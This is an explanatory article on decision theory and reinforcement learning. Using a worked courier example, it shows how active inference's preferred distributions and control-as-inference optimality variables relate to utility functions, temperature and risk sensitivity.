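# Recovering utility functions from prior preferences and optimality likelihoods

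## What does it mean to write a goal as a probability?

Control as inference and active inference are mathematical frameworks that treat choosing an action as a problem of statistical inference and express the agent's goals as probabilities. Control as inference belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. Active inference comes from theoretical neuroscience, where Karl Friston and his colleagues proposed it to explain how brains perceive and act.

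Classical decision theory represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities and its preferences as a separate utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, trace this division to von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944 and Savage in 1954. Writing goals as probabilities removes this division, so the same inference algorithms can handle both perception and planning, but it also makes it harder to tell what the agent wants. Comparing such a goal with an ordinary utility function requires translating it back, which is exact in some cases but changes the agent's preferences in others.

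### States, rewards and expected utility

At each step the agent is in some state s, a description of its situation, and takes an action a. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Often the agent cannot see the state and receives only an observation o, such as a sensor reading, whose probability depends on the state. A policy π is a rule that gives a probability to every action in every state, although many active-inference papers use the word for a fixed sequence of actions. A reward r(s,a) is a number for taking action a in state s. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes the standard problem as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

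A courier must deliver a parcel by van or by bicycle. The van arrives on time with probability 0.9 and the bicycle with probability 0.6. Arriving on time has utility 0 and arriving late has utility −1. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. This is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 for the van and −0.4 for the bicycle, so the van is better.

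The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. If both utilities are multiplied by ten and then increased by five, the van scores 4 and the bicycle 1, so the van still ranks higher. In expected utility theory, only adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number are sure to preserve every preference between gambles. Other changes can alter choices even when they leave the outcomes in the same order. For example, if the parcel can also get lost, with utility −2, the courier is indifferent between certain lateness and an even gamble between arriving on time and losing the parcel. If the utility of a lost parcel is −4 instead, the courier prefers certain lateness.

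Two measures from information theory recur throughout. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q, and is zero only when the two are equal. A coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.19 nats from a fair one.

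### One goal, two encodings

Control as inference adds an invented yes/no variable O, the optimality variable, to the agent's model of the world. In Levine's reading, O = 1 means that a step was optimal, and the reward sets its probability:

p(O=1 | s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/τ)

τ is the temperature, which we set to 1 for now. The courier's reward depends on how the delivery turns out, so we can use the outcome in place of the state and action. An on-time delivery is then labelled optimal with probability exp(0) = 1, and a late one with probability exp(−1), or about 0.37.

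The agent now assumes the stamp is there and infers which action came before it. A trip by van earns the stamp with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.937, and a trip by bicycle with probability 0.747. If the courier initially favours neither vehicle, Bayes' rule gives the van a probability of 0.937/(0.937 + 0.747), or 55.6 per cent, and the policy is to choose the van with that probability.

The exponential is useful over many steps, though it looks arbitrary for a single one. The probability that every step is optimal is the product of each step's probability, and a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum. Levine shows that, in a world without chance, a sequence of states and actions therefore has a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The sequence with the most reward is the most probable, and probability falls exponentially as total reward decreases.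 Rewards must never be above zero, because a probability cannot exceed one. If the rewards have a maximum, subtracting it from all of them ensures this.

Active inference adds no such variable. It encodes the goal in a preferred distribution over outcomes, one that gives high probability to what the agent wants:

P̃(o) ∝ exp(u(o)/τ)

The sign ∝ means that we divide the exponentials by their sum so that the results add up to one. For the courier, the exponentials are 1 and 0.37, which sum to 1.37, so P̃(on time) = 0.73 and P̃(late) = 0.27. Being on time is 2.72 times as probable as being late, which is also the ratio between the two chances of a stamp.

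Writing a goal as a probability is more natural for a living body than for a courier. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, connect it to homeostasis, in which an organism keeps a variable such as blood sugar within a range. Active inference replaces the target value with a distribution under which the desired sensory states are probable. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, use the term "prior preferences". On their account, a creature's probable states are by definition its characteristic ones, so high probability can be read as high value.

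A preferred distribution does not yet pick an action. Gottwald and Braun object to the obvious procedure of drawing an outcome from P̃ and then inferring which action would have led to it, because this chooses goals by their desirability alone and ignores whether the agent can reach them. In the courier example, the inferred action is the van with probability 0.6 for an on-time delivery and 0.2 for a late one. Weighting these by the outcomes' probabilities under P̃, 0.73 and 0.27, gives a 49.2 per cent chance of choosing the van, so the courier would take the worse vehicle slightly more often than the better one.

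To remedy this, Schwöbel and colleagues proposed in 2018 to multiply P̃ directly into the agent's model of outcomes. The van then scores 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.685 and the bicycle 0.546, and with exact inference the van's share is again 55.6 per cent. The factor of 1.37 that separates the two encodings appears in both scores and cancels. Gottwald and Braun show that this version of active inference is a special case of control as inference. Their argument does not extend to the more popular version, which scores policies by their expected free energy and so counts the information an action provides as well as the preferences it satisfies.

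### Where the goal enters the model

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, put active inference and control as inference into a common notation to find how they differ. They start from the premise that inference about states and actions contains no goal, so something has to bias it towards valuable outcomes. Control as inference keeps an unbiased model of the world and adds a separate optimality variable. Active inference leaves the model's structure unchanged but biases its predictions towards the observations the agent wants.

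Active inference puts the bias in the prior over observations, meaning their probability before one takes the hidden state into account. The likelihood is the probability of an observation given the state. When Millidge and colleagues moved the bias into the likelihood, the objective became the same as that of control as inference for an agent that can see the state. The observation channel then carries the goal and can no longer describe what the agent sees, whereas control as inference has a separate channel for each. Rewards also usually belong to states and actions in control as inference and to observations in active inference, but Millidge and colleagues treat this difference as minor because one can rewrite either in the other's terms.

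Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, restates the contrast as two questions an agent might ask. In control as inference, the agent asks what it will have done, assuming that it will have acted optimally. In active inference, it asks which actions are most likely, given its strong belief that it will see what it wants to see.

Millidge and colleagues score a plan by taking the logarithm of the preferred distribution and averaging it over the outcomes that the agent predicts for that plan. This does not require the agent to deceive itself about the consequences of its actions, as the term "biased model" can suggest. The courier can forecast a 90 per cent chance of punctuality by van while the preferred distribution, which expresses the goal, assigns the same event 73 per cent.

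Researchers disagree about how much active inference differs from control as inference. In 2020 Millidge and colleagues argued that where the goal is placed also changes how an agent explores, because active inference seeks out information whereas control as inference only tries actions at random. Millidge later traced the information-seeking to the choice of expected free energy as the objective. His thesis shows that the two frameworks differ by a single term under a different free-energy objective. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from inference-based control of partially observed systems and arrives at a formulation equivalent to active inference. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls active inference "a form of control-as-inference", one with preferred future observations and no explicit reward function. Some of this disagreement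 is about names, since "active inference" covers several objectives and a result about one may not hold for the others.

### Temperature

Temperature converts utility into log-probability. The form exp(u/τ) comes from statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution and energy takes the place of negative utility. A low temperature concentrates the preferred distribution on the best outcome, and a high one flattens it until all outcomes are equally probable. For the courier, with utilities 0 and −1:

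| τ | p(O=1 given late) | P̃(on time) | Probability of taking the van, given O=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 58.3% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 55.6% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 51.4% |

Utility and temperature enter both formulas only as the ratio u/τ, so doubling every utility has the same effect as halving the temperature. Levine remarks that an explicit temperature therefore adds no generality, because one can always absorb it into the reward. In expected utility theory the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, but here, with τ held fixed, changing the scale changes how often the courier takes the van.

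Levine also notes that as the temperature falls towards zero, the solution approaches the one from ordinary reward maximisation. This holds for the form of control as inference that maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, but not for the courier's probabilities in the table. Those level off at 60 per cent because the inference there includes a chance event between the action and the outcome.

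Notation for the temperature varies. Levine uses α for the temperature and τ for a trajectory. Gottwald and Braun use β for the inverse temperature, 1/τ, as do many active-inference papers. Papers on direct preference optimisation, a method for fine-tuning language models on human choices between answers, use β for the temperature itself. From here on, τ always means the number that divides utility.

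### Three tests for a translation

A translation between utilities and probabilities can preserve some things and lose others, so it helps to test them separately.

Two formulations pass the ranking test if they put all policies in the same order from best to worst. Rosas and colleagues apply this standard to risk attitudes. Policies can be scored by applying an increasing function to each return and averaging the results, and the order stays the same if the function's inverse is then applied to the average.

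Two goals pass the behaviour test if they lead the agent to take the same actions with the same probabilities. If the agent always takes the best policy, it is enough for both goals to rank the policies the same way, apart from ties. An agent that randomises may act differently even when the rankings match, because its probabilities also depend on how much better one policy is than another.

The range test checks whether one formulation can express every set of preferences that the other can. For instance, Millidge points out that a preferred distribution over whole sequences of observations can make what the agent wants tomorrow depend on what it gets today. A sum of rewards for each step cannot express this dependence unless the state includes a record of the past.

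A difference is notational only if the translation passes all three tests. By that standard, the courier's optimality variable and a preferred distribution multiplied into the model differ only in notation. Both rank vehicles by their chance of arriving on time, both lead to the van 55.6 per cent of the time, and with two outcomes both can express any finite difference in utility. Maximising expected utility differs from both in more than notation, because a courier who does so takes the van every time.

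## How is a utility function read off a preferred distribution?

The logarithm of a preferred distribution is a utility function. Because P̃(o) is proportional to exp(u(o)/τ), log P̃(o) equals u(o)/τ plus a constant. Neither the constant nor the scale 1/τ changes how actions rank by expected utility, so an agent that scores each action by the average of log P̃ over the action's outcomes ranks actions as an expected utility maximiser does.

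### The cross-entropy identity

Let Q be the agent's forecast for a given action, meaning the probability it assigns to each outcome if it takes that action. Let Z be the sum of exp(u(o)/τ) over all outcomes, which we assume are finite in number. Then P̃(o) = exp(u(o)/τ)/Z, and taking logarithms gives

log P̃(o) = u(o)/τ − log Z

Averaging both sides over Q and reversing the signs gives

−E_Q[log P̃] = −E_Q[u]/τ + log Z

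The left-hand side is the cross-entropy from Q to P̃. It measures how surprising the outcomes would be, on average, to an observer who expected them to follow P̃. On the right-hand side, only the expected utility E_Q[u] varies between actions. Ranking actions from lowest to highest cross-entropy therefore gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest expected utility.

For the courier with τ = 1, log Z is 0.313. A punctual delivery has a surprise of 0.313 nats and a late one 1.313 nats. The van's cross-entropy is 0.9 × 0.313 + 0.1 × 1.313 = 0.413, and the bicycle's is 0.713. Subtracting log Z from each leaves 0.1 and 0.4, the negatives of the two expected utilities.

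Solving the first equation for utility gives u(o) = τ log P̃(o) + τ log Z. If only P̃ is known, any positive τ and any constant in place of τ log Z will give a utility function that represents the same preferences between gambles. Conversely, any finite utilities over finitely many outcomes produce a preferred distribution. With infinitely many outcomes, Z can be infinite, in which case it cannot normalize the distribution. The translation passes both the ranking test and the range test when there are finitely many outcomes.

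Rosas and colleagues state the identity for whole trajectories with τ = 1, where expected return equals log Z minus the cross-entropy. They credit it to Ortega and Tishby in 2016 and Wentworth in 2021, and describe it as the foundation of active inference. The idea appeared earlier, in *A conversion between utility and information* (2009), where Ortega and Braun asked what form a reward must take if more probable events are always more rewarding and rewards add up. For example, the reward of having coffee and a croissant should equal the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given the coffee. The probability of having both is the product of the corresponding probabilities, so the reward has to turn products into sums. Ortega and Braun prove that only a positive multiple of log-probability does so.

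Unlike P̃, their distribution describes how an agent acts and what it expects to observe, so the agent's expected reward rises when it predicts its environment better. One of their simulated agents improves its score just by learning that a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The courier's P̃ is fixed and separate from the forecast, so only better deliveries can raise the courier's score.

### Why Z drops out

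Z is a sum over every possible outcome. It depends on the utilities and the temperature but not on what the agent does, so it adds the same amount to every action's score.

This would fail if a designer normalised the preferred distribution separately for each action, over only the outcomes that action can produce. Suppose the courier can also send the parcel by a train that always arrives late. Because lateness is the train's only outcome, it receives a preferred probability of 1, and the train's cross-entropy is zero, the best possible score. The van still scores 0.413 and the bicycle 0.713, so the train ranks first even though its expected utility, −1, is the lowest of the three.

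An agent built this way maximises E_Q[u] − τ log Z_a, where Z_a is the sum over the outcomes of action a. It therefore penalises an action for having good possible outcomes, however unlikely they are. A similar distortion arises over several steps if the designer normalises separately in each state, because −τ log Z(s) then acts as an extra reward, positive or negative, for reaching state s.

### Preferences as code lengths

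Cross-entropy also measures average message length. An efficient code uses short strings for common outcomes and long strings for rare ones, as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter E. The best code for a distribution uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p. This number can be fractional because it is an average over many outcomes encoded together. If the code is optimal for P̃ but the outcomes follow Q, the average message length in bits is the cross-entropy.

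In the LessWrong post *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) uses this fact to redescribe an expected utility maximiser as acting so that the world takes few bits to describe in a code designed for its goal. In his example, the code suits a world that probably contains a house. A pile of lumber then needs a longer description than a finished house, so building the house shortens the description. The courier's code uses 0.45 bits for a punctual delivery and 1.89 for a late one, so recording the results takes, on average, 0.60 bits per delivery by van and 1.03 by bicycle.

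A world with a short description in this sense can still be complicated, because the description's length depends entirely on the code, and the code comes from the utility function. One commenter wanted a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible, which makes the wall more complicated. Wentworth replied that the code can assign even longer strings to smooth walls.

Wentworth then splits the cross-entropy into the entropy of Q and the KL divergence of Q from P̃. Minimising the divergence alone would make the agent match its preferred distribution rather than maximise expected utility. He restores the equivalence by enlarging the outcome until its entropy is the same whatever the agent chooses. For the courier, the enlarged outcome would record whether the van would have been punctual, whether the bicycle would have been, and what happened to the parcel. The first two entries contain all the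 randomness, whichever vehicle the courier takes. If every combination of those two entries is equally desirable under the enlarged preferred distribution, the divergence again ranks vehicles by expected utility.

Wentworth thought Friston had probably said all this already. Another commenter, mattmacdermott, confirmed that the preference term in Friston's expected free energy is the same cross-entropy. He added that Friston often builds the preferred distribution by exponentiating and normalising a utility function (a softmax).

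### The order of the two distributions

Cross-entropy depends on the order of its two distributions, and this asymmetry was central to an exchange on LessWrong. In the comments on *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (Alexander, 2018), someone asked which probability distribution corresponds to maximising paperclips. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed P(w) ∝ exp(U(w)), where w is a possible world and U(w) is its utility. He claimed that "maximizing expected log probability under this distribution" is exactly the same as maximising expected utility.

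"Not so fast," a commenter replied, and offered a counterexample. There are two states, with U(0) = 0.001 and U(1) = 0. Action A leads to state 0 with probability 0.99 and action B with probability 0.5, so A has the higher expected utility. The preferred distribution is almost even, at 0.50025 for state 0 and 0.49975 for state 1. The commenter averaged the logarithm of each action's probabilities over this preferred distribution:

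- For A, 0.50025 × log 0.99 + 0.49975 × log 0.01 = −2.31.
- For B, log 0.5 = −0.69.

A higher score is better, so B ranks first. But Christiano's claim requires taking the weights from the action's outcomes and the logarithms from the preferred distribution. A then scores −0.6927 and B −0.6931, so A ranks first, as it should. The gap is tiny because the difference in utility is tiny. Christiano's wording allows either reading, since "under this distribution" can describe the averaging or the log-probability. The commenter acknowledged that taking the weights from the action's outcomes ranks A first, but objected that it "does not correspond to how inference is normally done".

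Only one order of the two distributions yields a utility function. In −E_Q[log P̃], each outcome contributes its probability under Q times a fixed number, as in an expected utility. In the swapped version, Q sits inside the logarithm, and no fixed numbers attached to the outcomes can reproduce the ranking. For example, if a third action C leads to state 0 with probability 0.01, then tossing a fair coin to choose between A and C leads to state 0 half the time, as B does. An expected utility maximiser can never strictly prefer that coin toss to both A and C, because the toss's expected utility is the average of theirs. Under the swapped version, the toss ranks above both, at −0.69 against −2.31 for each. An action that guaranteed the better state would even score minus infinity, because the preferred distribution gives the other state some probability.

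The swapped ranking also changes with the scale of the utilities. With U(1) = 0, changing U(0) from 0.001 to 10 multiplies the utility function by 10,000, which doesn't change the preferences between gambles.

| U(0) | Distribution that supplies the weights | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | The action's outcomes | −0.6927 | −0.6931 | A |
| 0.001 | The preferred distribution | −2.31 | −0.69 | B |
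| 10 | The action's outcomes | −0.10 | −5.00 | A |
| 10 | The preferred distribution | −0.01 | −0.69 | A |

In his reply, Christiano agreed that his formulation favours actions that generate a lot of entropy. That is true of the swapped score in the counterexample, where B scores higher because of its even spread, but not of the average of log P̃ over an action's outcomes, which the spread of Q does not raise by itself.

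### What the distribution adds: scale

The commenter had another objection, and this one stands. Rescaling a utility function, which leaves the preferences unchanged, changes the distribution that results from exponentiating it. A preferred distribution therefore contains more information than the utility function. The ratio of two outcomes' probabilities fixes the difference between their utilities in units of τ:

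log [P̃(a)/P̃(b)] = (u(a) − u(b))/τ

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, only the ratios between utility differences have meaning. Suppose two couriers both assign utilities of 0, −1 and −2 to a parcel arriving on time, arriving late and getting lost, but have different temperatures.

| | On time | Late | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P̃ at τ = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| P̃ at τ = 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |

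The two couriers would make the same choice between any gambles over these outcomes, as long as each takes the gamble with the higher expected utility. Squaring the first courier's probabilities and dividing each square by the sum of the squares gives the second courier's probabilities. More generally, Wentworth points out that raising a preferred distribution to any positive power and renormalising it doesn't change behaviour, so each utility function corresponds to a family of distributions.

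Christiano's paperclip example illustrates the same freedom. He suggested that each extra paperclip might make a world 10 per cent more likely for an agent that wants paperclips a little, and twice as likely for one that really wants them. Both agents prefer the gamble with the higher expected number of paperclips, but the second agent's log-probabilities rise about seven times as fast. Christiano said this difference determines how an agent trades paperclips off against "other kinds of surprise", and told the commenter that predicting behaviour takes a temperature as well as preferences.

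Wentworth argued in the comments on his post that compression gives improvements a meaningful size, which utility cannot do. But the number of bits depends on the temperature τ. Choosing the van over the bicycle saves 0.43 bits per delivery at τ = 1 and 0.87 at τ = 0.5, and the courier's preferences give no reason to choose either figure. The size is therefore meaningful only if something outside the utility function sets τ.

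While log P̃ is the only term in the objective, the extra information is harmless, because changing τ multiplies every gap between actions by the same factor and the best action stays the same. If the objective has a second term that doesn't scale with τ in the same way, changing τ can change the best action. For example, the van's advantage over the bicycle in expected log-preference is 0.3/τ. Suppose the objective also rewards clear observations, which gives the bicycle a 0.2 nat advantage over the van. At τ = 1 the van still wins by 0.1 nats. At τ = 2 the van's advantage in expected log-preference falls to 0.15 nats and the bicycle wins, although the courier's preferences between gambles have not changed.

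Active inference usually includes such a term. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) defines expected free energy as a weighted sum of the expected negative log-preference and ambiguity, the uncertainty about observations that remains when the state is known. When the agent can see the state, *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the KL divergence from the preferred distribution, which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of Q.

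The added term can also represent the effort of deciding. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) models a decision-maker who starts from a default policy and incurs a penalty for departing from it, equal to a temperature τ times the KL divergence between the new policy and the default. The best policy multiplies each option's default probability by exp(U/τ) and renormalises. At a very low temperature the decision-maker picks the option with the highest utility, and at a very high one it stays close to the default. Doubling every utility while keeping τ fixed therefore shifts the policy towards the better options.

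Modellers therefore have to choose a scale, even if they mean only to specify preferences. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) simulates agents deciding how much to invest with different partners. It assigns utilities from 5 to 12.5 to the possible payoffs and divides them by an explicit temperature before applying the softmax. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) has no separate temperature. To encourage a beam to deform, it raises the log-preference by 1 for each step up in sensor amplitude, which makes each level 2.72 times as probable as the one below. Steps of 10 would express the same preferences between gambles over amplitudes, but would give them ten times the weight relative to any information the agent could gain.

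## Does inferring the actions that lead to success maximise expected utility?

Inferring the actions that lead to success maximises expected utility, but the utility function is the probability of success, not its logarithm. Exact conditioning, which computes the true posterior given O = 1, averages the probability of success over an action's outcomes before taking a logarithm, whereas an agent that averages log P̃ takes the logarithm first. The order makes no difference when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, exact conditioning with the probability of success set to exp(r) makes the agent risk-seeking with respect to the reward r.

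### Backward messages

Levine finds the policy with an algorithm that starts at the last step, T, and works back to the first. At each step t it computes a backward message, the probability that this step and all later ones are optimal, given the current state and action. We write it as m_t(s,a) and keep τ at 1. At the last step only one reward remains, so m_T(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)). At an earlier step, the current step must be optimal and so must everything that follows from the next state s′. The agent does not know s′ in advance, so it averages over the possibilities:

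m_t(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) × Σ p(s′|s,a) m_{t+1}(s′)

Here m_{t+1}(s′) is the average of the next step's messages over the actions available in s′, weighted by the actions' prior probabilities. Levine takes this prior to be uniform, so by Bayes' rule the probability of an action given success is proportional to its message.

Logarithms turn the messages into something like the value functions of reinforcement learning. With Q(s,a) = log m(s,a) and V(s) = log m(s), the recursion becomes

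Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

The Bellman equation, the usual recursion for the value of an action, has E[V(s′)] as its last term. Inferring the actions that lead to success replaces this term with log E[exp V(s′)]. If an action can lead to only one next state, the logarithm cancels the exponential and both equations give r + V(s′). If the possible next states differ in value, log E[exp V(s′)] is greater than E[V(s′)]. Levine calls the resulting Q-functions optimistic, because one excellent next state can dominate the average even if more likely ones are terrible.

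### A gamble on a mountain pass

Suppose the courier has to get a parcel across a mountain. The valley road always makes it late, for a reward of −1. The pass gives an even chance of delivering it on time, for a reward of 0, or ruining it, for a reward of −10. The expected rewards are −1 for the valley road and −5 for the pass.

Exact conditioning gives the valley road a probability of success of exp(−1) = 0.368 and the pass a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × exp(−10) = 0.500. The logarithms are −1 and −0.69, so the pass scores higher, and with a uniform prior the courier takes it 58 per cent of the time.

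The ruined parcel barely affects this result, because exp(−10) is already close to zero. If the reward for ruining the parcel were −1,000,000 instead of −10, the expected reward of the pass would fall to −500,000, but its score would fall only from −0.69310 to −0.69315.

Conditioning on success also changes what the courier believes about the mountain. Given that the courier took the pass and succeeded, the probability of a good crossing rises from 50 per cent to 99.995 per cent. Someone who learned of a successful delivery would be right to conclude this, but the courier has not succeeded yet, and assuming success does not make the crossing safer.

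Levine describes this as a control problem in which the agent assumes that it can influence chance events, with a KL divergence penalty for departing from their true probabilities. For true probabilities p, log E[exp V] is the maximum of E_q[V] − KL(q‖p) over all distributions q. Raising the chance of a good crossing from one half to nearly one incurs a penalty of about log 2, or 0.69 nats, which accounts for almost the whole score of the pass. An agent that could really change the odds under this penalty would be right to do so.

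### Expected utility with a different utility function

A trajectory with total reward R is optimal with probability exp(R), so an action's probability of success is the average of exp(R) over its outcomes. This is an expected utility with exp(R) as the utility function. In the mountain example, the utilities are 1 for a parcel that arrives on time, 0.37 for a late one and 0.00005 for a ruined one. A courier who always takes the route with the higher probability of success has coherent preferences between gambles, but they differ from those of a courier who maximises expected reward.

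The exponential keeps outcomes in the same order but changes the distances between them. In reward, the step from ruined to late is nine times as large as the step from late to on time. In exp(R), it is smaller (0.37 against 0.63), so the courier risks ruin to avoid being late.

Changing the temperature τ therefore changes the shape of the utility function exp(R/τ) as well as its scale, and can reverse a ranking of actions. To compare temperatures in units of reward, we can convert each probability of success into the certain reward that gives the same probability, τ log E[exp(R/τ)]. The valley road scores −1 at every temperature.

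| τ | Pass, exact conditioning | Share taking the pass | Pass, expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.35 | 78.7% | −5 |
| 1 | −0.69 | 57.6% | −5 |
| 2 | −1.37 | 45.4% | −5 |
| 5 | −2.83 | 40.9% | −5 |

The ranking switches at a temperature of about 1.44. Rosas and colleagues give an approximation that explains the trend. When the temperature τ is high, the score is roughly the expected return plus 1/(2τ) times its variance. Raising the temperature shrinks the variance term, so the score approaches the expected return.

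When an agent makes a sequence of decisions, the messages average over later actions as well as over chance. An action's message is the expected value of exp(R) if the agent chooses all its later actions at random from the prior. Suppose one road gives the courier R = −0.5 whatever happens next, while another leads to a junction where one turning gives R = 0 and the other gives R = −10. No chance is involved, and the best plan is to take the second road and then the turning with R = 0. But the messages are 0.61 for the first road and 0.50 for the second, so exact conditioning makes the first road more probable.

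*Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) notes that the exact recursion resembles the Bellman equation for risk-seeking control but is not identical to it. One difference is that risk-seeking control assumes the best later action will be taken, whereas the messages average over later actions. In the road example, risk-seeking control would choose the second road.

### The variational version

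Variational inference usually replaces a distribution that is hard to compute with the closest member of a simpler family. Levine uses it to prevent the agent from revising its beliefs about chance. The derivation has five steps:

1. Write the probability of success as a sum over trajectories, p(O=1) = Σ p(trajectory) exp(R). Each p(trajectory) is a product of the probabilities of the initial state, the actions and the transitions between states.
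2. Introduce another distribution over trajectories, q. By Jensen's inequality, log p(O=1) is at least E_q[log p(trajectory) + R − log q(trajectory)]. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence of q from the exact posterior, so an unrestricted q would simply reproduce exact conditioning.
3. Restrict q. It must use the true probabilities for the initial state and the transitions, which leaves only the policy π free to change.
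4. Cancel the terms that log p(trajectory) and log q(trajectory) now share. With a uniform prior over actions, what remains, apart from a constant, is E_q[Σ (r(s,a) − log π(a|s))].
5. Maximise this from the last step backwards. The solution is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a) and Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)].

The recursion now averages the values of the next states directly, as the Bellman equation does. The −log π term is the entropy bonus, a reward for randomness in the policy. In the mountain example, there are no later decisions, so Q is the expected reward, which is −1 for the valley road and −5 for the pass. The odds of taking the pass are exp(−4) to 1, so the courier takes it 1.8 per cent of the time.

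The restriction lets the agent infer from success which action it will take, but nothing about events outside its control, so the chance of a good crossing stays at 50 per cent. The same holds for facts settled before the agent acts. If snow may already have closed the pass, assuming success cannot make it more likely that the pass is open. A weather forecast could still change that probability, because it is evidence about the snow.

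The result is a poor approximation to the exact posterior. In the mountain example, log p(O=1) is −0.83, but the best permitted q reaches only −1.67. A courier who wants a high expected reward should still use the approximation. Levine concedes that departing from the framework of graphical models in this way is "perhaps a bit unsatisfying".

### Risk-sensitive control

Exponential utilities have a longer history in control theory. Rosas and colleagues trace risk-sensitive control to work by Howard and Matheson in 1972 and by Whittle in 1981. Risk-sensitive control ranks policies by (1/θ) log E[exp(θR)]. The agent is risk-seeking when θ is positive and risk-averse when θ is negative. As θ approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary average, E[R].

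Rosas and colleagues apply the same formula twice in one recursion, once over actions and once over chance events, with a separate parameter for each. At infinity the formula picks out the maximum, which is how an ordinary optimiser treats its own actions. Both versions of control as inference then fit into the same family:

| Method | θ over actions | θ over chance events | Score of the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
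| Maximising expected reward | ∞ | 0 | −5 |
| Variational version, τ = 1 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Exact conditioning, τ = 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.69 |
| Risk-seeking control | ∞ | 1 | −0.69 |
| Risk-averse control | ∞ | −1 | −9.31 |

Under exact conditioning, θ over chance events is 1/τ, which is always positive. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) therefore calls control as inference "inherently 'risk seeking'". As it optimises, the paper's method also adjusts the factor that multiplies the cost. This factor rises when the average cost falls, so the controller becomes more risk-seeking as its plan improves.

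Optimism about an uncertain reward can still be useful if the agent can learn from the result and choose again. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) illustrates this with a problem in which one action always gives a reward of 1 and many others give slightly less. Another action gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. Soft Q-learning, an algorithm that follows from the variational version, scores this unknown action at its expected reward of 0, so the agent rarely tries it. But a single trial would show which reward it gives, and the agent could then either keep choosing it for 2 each time or go back to the action that gives 1.

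Their alternative, K-learning, applies the log-average-exponential to the agent's uncertainty about the payoff. At a temperature of 1, the unknown action then scores 1.3, more than the safe action. O'Donoghue and colleagues measured each algorithm's regret, the reward it loses by not knowing the payoffs from the start. The best possible regret was 1.5. K-learning's was at most 2.2, while soft Q-learning's grew with the number of actions. K-learning also reduces its bonus for an action as the agent gains experience of it. The courier has nothing comparable to learn about the mountain pass, since the courier already knows the odds and one good crossing does not make the next one safer.

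### Success in proportion to utility

If the probability of success acts as the utility function, a designer who wants to maximise expected reward can make success linear in reward. This encoding is older than the exponential one in Levine's tutorial. Cooper (1988), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, used it to solve decision problems with software built for inference. An influence diagram is a network of chance events, decisions and a value that depends on them, whereas a belief network contains only chance events. Cooper replaced the value v with a yes/no variable whose probability of "yes" is

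(v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min)

where v_min and v_max are the lowest and highest possible values. This probability is 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. Averaging it over an action's outcomes gives the expected value on a scale from 0 to 1, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

In Cooper's example, a hidden condition has probability 0.62 given the evidence. The first action is worth 4 if the condition holds and −1 if it does not, and the second is worth −3 if it holds and 7 if it does not. The rescaled values are 0.7 and 0.2 for the first action and 0 and 1 for the second, so the success probabilities are 0.51 and 0.38. Undoing the rescaling turns 0.51 into 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1, the expected value of the first action. The exponential encoding with exact conditioning reverses the choice. After subtracting 7 from every value to keep the exponentials from exceeding one, the first action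 scores −3.47 and the second −0.97.

In the courier example, the linear encoding gives success probabilities of 1 for an on-time parcel, 0.9 for a late one and 0 for a ruined one. The valley road succeeds with probability 0.9 and the pass with probability 0.5.

Cooper computed the probability of success for each action and chose the action with the highest. Shachter and Peot (1992), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, instead inferred the decision from success. They proved that, if all decisions are equally likely beforehand, the most probable decision given success is the one with the highest expected utility. This follows from Bayes' rule, because a uniform prior multiplies every option's probability of success by the same number and so doesn't change their order. If the prior favoured the pass 70 to 30, the pass would have a weight of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and the valley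 road 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the pass would be the most probable decision given success even though the valley road has the higher expected utility.

The theorem requires the agent to take the most probable decision. A courier who draws a route from the posterior takes the valley road only 64 per cent of the time. The linear encoding therefore ranks decisions in the same order as expected utility, but an agent that randomises will not always choose the one with the highest expected utility.

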